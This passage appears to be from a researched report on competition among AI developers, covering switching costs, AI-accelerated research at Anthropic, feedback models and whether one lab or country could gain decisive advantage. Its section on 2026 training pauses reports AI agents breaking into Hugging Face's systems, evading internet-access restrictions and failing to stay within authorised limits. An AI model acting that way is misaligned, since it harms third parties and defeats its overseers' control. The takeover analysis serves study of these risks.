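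A company has more to move than an individual user does. It may have connected a model to its customer records, written hundreds of instructions for it and tested the results. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A company can therefore keep many of its connections when it changes models, though it still has to check that the new model behaves acceptably.

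Whether switching is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the customer spends. If moving costs $500,000 in staff time and a rival is 20% cheaper, a company that buys 1,000 subscriptions at $20 a month would save $48,000 a year and need over ten years to recover the cost. A company that spends $10 million a year on tokens would recover it in three months. The biggest customers therefore have the strongest reason to keep an alternative ready.

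Many companies already use several models. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said their companies used five or more, up from 29% a year earlier. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, lets programmers choose between models from several developers in the same window. Customers' habits and settings stay tied to the owner of such an interface, while the developers whose models it offers compete for each job.

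Control of the interface can therefore matter more than control of the model. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns that large technology companies can use their control of distribution to favour their own AI products. Mehta's ruling still lets Google pay to make its AI apps the default, as long as it makes new deals every year. American states have asked the appeals court to ban payments for default search placement, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Apple has agreed to build Google's Gemini models into its assistant, Siri. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic can seriously weaken Google's market power while Google is the default on both Apple and Android phones.

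Microsoft's experience suggests that making a product the default isn't always enough to win users. It put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office, which hundreds of millions of people use at work. Yet when the Reuters Institute surveyed about 12,000 people in six countries in the summer of 2025, only 6% had used Copilot in the past week, compared with 22% for ChatGPT. A default seems to work best when people notice little difference between products, as with search engines, and less well when they have already chosen something else.

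### Who has the customers

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI was well ahead in users and revenue even though rivals' models were about as good, and attributed this to its early start. Its lead among consumers has lasted, but Google has become a large competitor. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 11% of respondents used Gemini weekly, half the share that used ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users and Google reported over 750 million monthly users for the Gemini app. The real gap is wider than these numbers suggest, because a monthly count includes people who used the app only once that month, though Google's count leaves out people who see AI answers in its search engine.

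Business customers have been less loyal to the early leader. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic and so has an interest in the result, surveyed about 500 American companies in late 2025. It estimated that OpenAI received 27% of business spending on access to language models, down from 50% in 2023, while Anthropic's share had risen from 12% to 40%. It put Google's share at 21%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue since then is consistent with this shift.

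An earlier Menlo survey in 2025 found that only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. OpenAI could still lose share when so few customers switched because the market was growing rapidly. If a market triples and no existing customer leaves, a newcomer that wins 60% of the new spending will have 40% of the market. Switching costs will matter more once fewer companies are buying AI for the first time.

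Switching costs are more likely to preserve several developers than to reduce them to one. If customers are reluctant to move, a developer that pulls ahead takes less revenue from its rivals, so its better models bring in less money to pay for more compute. Its rivals keep an income while they try to catch up. The leader would benefit more if its product were easy to move to and hard to leave, for example if it could import customers' histories from rivals but rivals could not import histories from it.

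User data does even less to create a single leader across countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and the Chinese government blocks ChatGPT, so Chinese developers can learn from a huge domestic market that their American rivals cannot reach. Elsewhere, Chinese companies attract many customers with open-weight models. But customers who run these models on their own computers send no conversations back to the developers, who therefore give up much of the data that their popularity would otherwise bring.

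## How much AI speeds up AI research

AI developers also use their own models to build the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, the next improvement arrives sooner, which raises the own-feedback rate, φ. The size of the effect depends on how much of the research the models can do.

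### What models do in the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if it saw easy documents before hard ones. The researcher writes code to sort the documents, trains one small model on sorted documents and another on unsorted ones, and compares their scores. Then the researcher decides whether to try the method on a larger model, change it or drop it. This research cycle goes from an idea to code, an experiment, an analysis and a decision about what to do next.

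Models are strongest in the middle of this cycle. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can work out how to solve an engineering problem once somebody has set the goal, and it matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Models can also check finished work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But Cunningham and colleagues note that in developers' own tests, models still solve few complex debugging problems, even though they generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program.

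Models can suggest ideas too, and cheap testing makes it less important to pick the right one at the start. One Anthropic researcher told the testing organisation METR that the company was finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

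AI research still depends mostly on people to choose what to pursue and to know when a result is good enough. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude is not yet doing major research on its own, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs of it in several parts of the training process. Trehan and Chopra (2026), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI systems doing research have weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

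### What the developers' statistics count

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

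Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning it does the work from end to end while people supervise. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has repeated the ratings.

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher, a model that could advance work on deep learning and alignment, by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

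### Why automating most of the work can save little time

Anthropic's statistics measure how much of the work AI does, which can be very different from how much faster research goes. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

In a hypothetical 100-hour research cycle, the researcher spends 10 hours on the idea, 40 on code, 10 on analysis and 10 on choosing the next step, and the experiment runs for 30.

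| What AI does ten times as fast | Hours the cycle takes | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the code | 71 | 1.4 times |
| All the code | 64 | 1.6 times |
| Code and analysis | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Everything except running the experiment | 37 | 2.7 times |

Even if AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the 100-hour cycle would still take 30 hours, so research could go at most 3.3 times as fast. If AI did 55% of the cycle twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the cycle would take about half as long. Engineers can therefore truthfully report very large gains on their own tasks while their company's progress only doubles.

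The formula is too pessimistic where a developer can rearrange its work. Agents can prepare the next ten experiments while one is running, and staff who no longer write code can spend their time on the steps that AI does badly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by letting the developer assign people and compute to whichever research tasks help most. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The second effect matters more as the first one grows. In the extreme case where no task can make up for another, a human-only share of 20% limits research to five times its original speed, however many agents the developer runs. Reducing that share to 10% raises the limit to ten times.

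### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between mid-August and late October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including three recent unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which also draws on unpublished evidence, is that progress is about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

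METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Read literally, this means that progress became twice as fast as before, but would have been only 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI, so that help multiplied the speed by about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks hiring, new data or a single discovery could have started the acceleration but not sustained it for so long. The scores also began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which fits METR's explanation.

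According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the score trend differently because Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he estimates a speed-up of only 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. But outsiders cannot check the main reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

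Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the idea and points to these redactions, METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's upcoming share sale. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic, which had said publicly in August that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

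METR cautions that the acceleration may not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade, to messier work, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. Part of the speed-up could therefore be Anthropic catching up, although Anthropic could also have tuned its models less closely to the tests than the other companies did.

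Staff opinions are weaker evidence still. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey because of the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% is out of date, but there is little reason to think that people's estimates have become more accurate.

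The August figure mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Using the company's private numbers, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, just under the twofold line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since changed its position, stating in a later filing for the share sale that it has crossed its line, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

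Estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more only six weeks before METR's report, and that a later Anthropic document put it at about 1.7. Including the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

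### When progress feeds on itself

A developer could double its research speed once and then stay at that pace. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, even though the easiest discoveries are made first. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure which of these effects is stronger. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and *r* is the number of times it doubles each time the total effort ever put into AI software doubles.

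Let A be efficiency and E be cumulative research effort, both starting at 1. Then

A = E^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that nobody adds any chips. The number of AI researchers that the chips can run is proportional to A, so E grows at a rate proportional to A, which is E^r. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

E^(r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates as effort accumulates, without more hardware. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace.

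The same result follows from counting doublings. Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but twice as many AI researchers are available to do the work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the previous one. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
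|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 32 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 25 days |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in 2025 that *r* could well be above 1. The central estimate in Davidson's work that year was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both the top and bottom rows of the table. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. It attributes the wide ranges to researchers' poor measures of the effort put into AI software and the resulting improvement.

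### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop it

The derivation of *r* treats research as something that more researchers can always speed up. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if nobody adds chips, a million AI researchers would have to share the same ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research output with a standard production function:

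(γ × K^((s−1)/s) + (1 − γ) × L^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of work that human and AI researchers do, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the next table, both inputs have equal weight, and compute stays fixed while the number of researchers increases.

| *s* | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 1,000 times the researchers |
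|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

When *s* is below 1, output approaches a ceiling. Without more chips, progress could then accelerate only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would speed up. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. When *s* is above 1, researchers can work around the shortage of chips, and progress can accelerate if *r* is above 1. When *s* is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* would have to exceed 2.

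Whitfill and Wu estimated *s* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's DeepMind between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58.

However, companies may have bought the extra compute because useful experiments had become larger. As the biggest models grew, testing a method at a similar scale took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

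The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

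One reply to the objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, or test a method on a model a thousandth the size and extrapolate. Human researchers already do this, so it speeds up research only if AI becomes better at it than they are. Another reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for improved algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. But more efficient training also lets a developer build more capable models, and testing a method on those models may take as much compute as before. The second reply therefore depends on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size as the best models improve.

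METR looked for shortages of compute, data and ideas at Anthropic and found nothing likely to stop the acceleration within a year. The finding is weaker evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed, because Anthropic is using more computing power than before. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### How strong the feedback is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency does not double research effort. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far research effort falls short of doubling. They put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Past results suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For feedback to sustain itself with no extra staff or chips, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise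 it by about 15% per point.

One estimate, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report, is that each point has added about 9% to research effort since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The 9% figure has been rising, though, and could reach 15% soon.

The comparison depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress as high as tenfold. With that figure, *r* would be about 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, and the feedback would already sustain itself. If coding agents have made research effort grow fivefold a year instead of threefold, *r* would be about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to 23%. The 9% figure is also based on the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts.

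METR's later finding is compatible with this calculation, because Anthropic's progress could double in speed while its staff and compute were growing even if it would have slowed without that growth. The finding does suggest that AI contributes more than many researchers had assumed, and METR could not rule out a much greater acceleration within six months.

An acceleration could also run out if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles, but further work on the same part can gain almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a trained model run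 faster, and less with the basic design of models, where testing an idea is expensive.

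## Whether automated research would let one actor pull away

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as it was a year ago, yet its rivals are still only months behind. If AI took over nearly all the research, a lead of the same number of months could mean a much larger gap in capability, because the leader would make much more progress each month.

### Leads in time and leads in capability

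Suppose a follower reaches every level of effective compute exactly six months after the leader. While effective compute triples each year, the leader has about 1.7 times as much as the follower. If progress speeds up to tenfold a year, the same six months become a 3.2-fold gap, and at 100-fold a year they become a tenfold gap. The rule is

gap = R^L

where R is the yearly growth factor and L is the lead in years.

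| Lead in time | Gap at 3 times a year | Gap at 10 times a year | Gap at 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 months | 3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |

As research speeds up, the gap between leader and follower widens even if the leader is no better at research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* uses the comparison to correct his 2019 essay on decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which argued that a leader would lengthen its lead by hoarding ideas. He later realised he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If everyone innovates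 ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Copying shortens the lead in time further. In the two-developer model, the leader's speed grows at the own-feedback rate, φ, and the gap grows at φ − σ, where σ is the catch-up rate. The lead in time is roughly the gap divided by the leader's speed, so it changes at the rate

(φ − σ) − φ = −σ

Strong feedback therefore can't stop copying from shortening a lead in time, though it can still widen the gap in capability. For example, with φ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a leader might start six months ahead while effective compute is tripling each year. A year later, progress has sped up to about 20-fold a year and the capability gap has grown from 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold, but the lead in time has fallen to under four months.

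Whether the size of a lead or its duration matters depends on what the leader wants to do. A large gap in capability might be enough to win a contest between hacking systems. Building factories or weapons takes time, and a leader that is ten times as capable for only six weeks may not finish any.

### The argument that one developer would pull away

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that if one project builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a few months before its rivals, it could use those months to stop them. Much depends on how long the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, sets out his three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI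 starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. A leader three months ahead of its nearest rival would go through a one-week takeoff alone, but several projects would probably go through a ten-year takeoff together.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, partly because a new AI system might be able to draw on large amounts of unused computing power and data. A critic in *Superintelligence 6* replied that developers had probably used up these reserves already, and that each could give only one boost anyway. The reply looks stronger now that developers are competing for scarce chips.

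Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of all others during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years in AI might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. No country got 30 years ahead in the nineteenth century, because secrets leak from whole economies over decades, whereas one company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. He still stands by these points, but he no longer thinks the lead would lengthen by itself.

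Forethought adds that whoever runs the first project to build AI as generally capable as humans (AGI) would decide whose instructions the AI follows. The project could then use its AI to develop the next system and keep control of that one too.

All these versions depend on one developer automating its research well before the others, keeping its best system for itself, and improving that system faster than its secrets leak.

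### Hanson's case for shared progress

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in a long debate in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became MIRI. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights, build an AI that could improve itself, and overtake everyone else within weeks. Hanson replied that useful intelligence is a collection of many skills and facts, which different groups improve separately. Most innovations are small, and groups sell, license or copy them. AI might therefore make the world economy double every month or so without any one firm leaving the rest behind.

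He also appealed to history. Humans displaced their closest relatives almost entirely, farmers partly displaced and partly absorbed foragers, and industry spread between countries that traded with and copied one another. The gains from each change were shared more widely than those from the one before.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with a similar view, argued in a discussion led by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, that a team with a $1 billion budget would still account for only a modest share of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. Today's leaders start with far more resources than that team. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, about 1,500 times Anthropic's revenue run rate in October. Christiano allowed for one exception, in which AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources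 could then end up with 90% of them before anyone reacted.

Events since 2008 have partly contradicted both men. A few companies built broadly capable systems with one general method, where Hanson had expected many specialised parts. But the method spread within months, as he would have predicted, and the leading companies depend on outside suppliers for chips, electricity and money. His argument therefore seems stronger for physical inputs than for ideas. If one company's AI produced most of the new ideas internally, it might have little need to trade them.

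### How long the leader would be alone

The leader gains most between automating its own research and its closest rival doing the same. If that gap lasts four months, the rival's effective compute keeps growing threefold a year, and automation doubles the leader's speed, so that its effective compute grows ninefold a year, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4. If automation instead raises the leader's growth to 100-fold a year, the advantage grows by a factor of 3.2 in four months, or 33 in a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI heavily in their own research and trade places at the top of the rankings, so a gap of a year between them seems unlikely.

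A company that keeps its best model to itself can still earn revenue by selling its second-best, as long as that model is better than anything its competitors sell. Otherwise it would depend on investors or a rich parent company, and would need more of their money each year to keep up with rivals that sell their best models.

Rivals also have their own chips. If the leader owns 20% of the frontier developers' chips and its software is 3.2 times as efficient as everyone else's, it has 0.64 units of effective compute, and the others have 0.8 combined. If its software is ten times as efficient, it has 2 units to their 0.8. These figures overstate the rivals' strength, because the rivals would have to work together to pool their compute, and many copies of a weaker model may be unable to do what a stronger one can.

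The gains may also run out. Suppose software can become at most 1,000 times as efficient on a given set of chips. If efficiency grows 100-fold a year, the leader reaches this limit after 18 months, and a follower six months behind reaches it after 24. The leader stays ten times ahead until it stops improving, and the gap then shrinks to nothing over the next six months. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to turn it into something that lasts, such as control of most of the world's chip production.

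A rival can close most of the gap by stealing the leader's weights, which give it the automated researcher as well as the product. If the leader's effective compute is growing 100-fold a year and the rival needs a month to put the stolen model to work, a tenfold gap shrinks to about 1.5-fold, provided that the rival has as many chips as the leader.

Automation may make such thefts rarer. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that once AI does the research, no human will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to be much better at computer security than its rivals' AI is at breaking in. This is plausible for the details of new methods, but people would still run the data centres, and a company in a hurry may not have secured them well. The Soviet Union had spies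 in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to test its own bomb, but it had to build an industry to make the material, which a rival copying a file would not need to do.

### The pauses of 2026

The argument depends on a leader using its best system as fast as it can, but in 2026 the leaders sometimes did not. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

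In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent OpenAI was training got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then went further, saying it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they use tools, until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

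Withholding a model from release normally supports the argument that one developer could pull away, since the developer can keep using the model while its rivals can't learn from it. But a model has to run code and experiments to do AI research, so a ban on tool use stops the developer from using its own best model for that work. If each new system is harder to control, the leader will face the problem first and may have to slow down while its followers catch up.

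The pauses were too short to test this properly. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress adds about half a point, which is less than the usual margin of error. Anthropic took the record from OpenAI by 5 points on 9 November, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that came from OpenAI's September pause. By 17 November OpenAI was releasing new flagship models again.

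In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that it should. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The effect on the leader's position would depend on the kind of agreement. Take a leader that is six months and 3.2-fold ahead while progress runs at tenfold a year:

- If it pauses alone for three months, its lead falls to 1.8-fold.
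- If every developer slows to threefold a year, the gap is still 3.2-fold, but the follower now needs just over a year to cover it. Copying would normally continue, and with σ at 0.5 and no feedback the gap would fall to about twofold within a year.
- If every developer agrees to stop at the same level of capability, the follower arrives six months after the leader and the gap disappears.

A speed limit could thus preserve a lead for longer, so a follower has good reason to refuse one. The leader has good reason to refuse a ceiling, because it would remove the lead.

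The AI Futures Project wants countries to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, as Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research. This openness would help each side check that the other is keeping to the agreement. But it would also make copying easier, which should narrow the gap between them.

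Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a country far ahead can slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken, so going faster early could mean less of a race later. But it adds that a country that has justified its project as a race against China might find it politically hard to stop.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

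A country with the best AI could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew much larger than all the others together. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies that all grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, and a larger economy may grow at a faster rate than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

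Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output, the other has 40%, and they start by growing at 20% and 13% a year. After four years the larger bloc has 78% of world output, and after 4.9 years it has 96%. The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output after five years, so it must fail before then, but it shows how quickly a majority could grow.

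The country has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all had the same technology and traded with one another. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

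Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Other companies there could then take the robots apart and copy them. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. Even then, others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless it had already seized new resources such as solar energy in space.

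A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive buildings and machines. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI buys $1 trillion of them and has nine months before a rival catches up. It would have to double its holdings every month to overtake everyone else in that time. Davidson had estimated that its holdings would double about once a year at first, which would give the company $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since become somewhat more optimistic about the speed, because a company that had already automated its software research might have much better AI by then.

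In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs and asks when a temporary lead becomes permanent. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead in technology, adoption and hardware. Better AI then leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more chips, while the spread of technology between the blocs tends to narrow the gap. Across 4,000 runs of the model with randomly chosen assumptions, the gap closed in about a fifth. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years.

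These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, the assumptions let a lead in AI technology directly speed up its own growth, which is much of what is in dispute. The length of the head start mattered less. With quick investment, a 100-fold gap appeared in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one. Such gaps took about ten years on average to appear, even with self-reinforcing technology. The model does not include alliances or wars.

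### Force, supplies and resistance

A leader in a hurry might use force. *The free world must prevail*, part of a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* mentions drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyberattacks as possible means. Forethought suggests that the first superintelligent project might sabotage other powers' AI projects or disarm those powers without bloodshed.

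AI could design a weapon quickly, but people or robots would still have to obtain materials, build factories and test the result. Cyberattacks need none of this, so they are the fastest way to turn a lead in software into power over rivals. But an attacker can't be sure of disabling every nuclear missile this way, especially those on submarines, and missing even one could be catastrophic.

A company could instead try to hold back its rivals. Davidson suggests that it might use its better models to attract enough investment to buy up most AI chips, or lobby for regulations that keep others out. But chip suppliers have good reason to keep several customers, and governments could block such purchases. A government can deny inputs such as chips more effectively than a company can, as American export controls show, but the targeted country then has a strong reason to build its own supply.

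The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, are the closest precedent for a short monopoly on a decisive technology. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The United States chose not to, and might not have succeeded if it had tried, given how few bombs it had at first and how much destruction the Soviet Union had already survived in the Second World War.

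By the same logic, a weaker country that expects its rival to become unbeatable next year may prefer to sabotage the rival's data centres now. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of such sabotage to deter every country from trying to dominate the others, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The threat is credible because data centres are large and hard to hide, but a country may misjudge how close its rival is to dominance and attack unnecessarily. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and deter attacks instead of entering an all-out race.

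Economic resistance also depends on timing. In Sytsma's model, the follower can try to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research. Sytsma took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measures prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases where growth came mainly from reinvestment, but in only 12% where AI progress reinforced itself. Acting before the gap reached fivefold roughly doubled the 12% figure. Rivals would therefore have to join forces while the leader still looked like an ordinary competitor and many of them were making money from trading with it.

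## Mergers, acquisitions and partnerships among AI companies

A merger between two leading AI developers leaves one fewer, but its effect on competition depends on which companies combine. If the second- and third-largest developers merge, the leader faces a stronger competitor. If the leader buys either of them instead, it faces less competition because it has removed a company that might have stopped it.

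By 3 December 2026, no two of the leading developers had merged. AI companies have made many other deals, and the table gives examples of each main kind. The prices for xAI and Cursor are the value of the SpaceX shares their owners received.

| Kind of deal | Example | Date | Price | Effect on the number of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of two developers | Google Brain and DeepMind | April 2023 | None, since Alphabet owned both | Two research groups became one, within one company |
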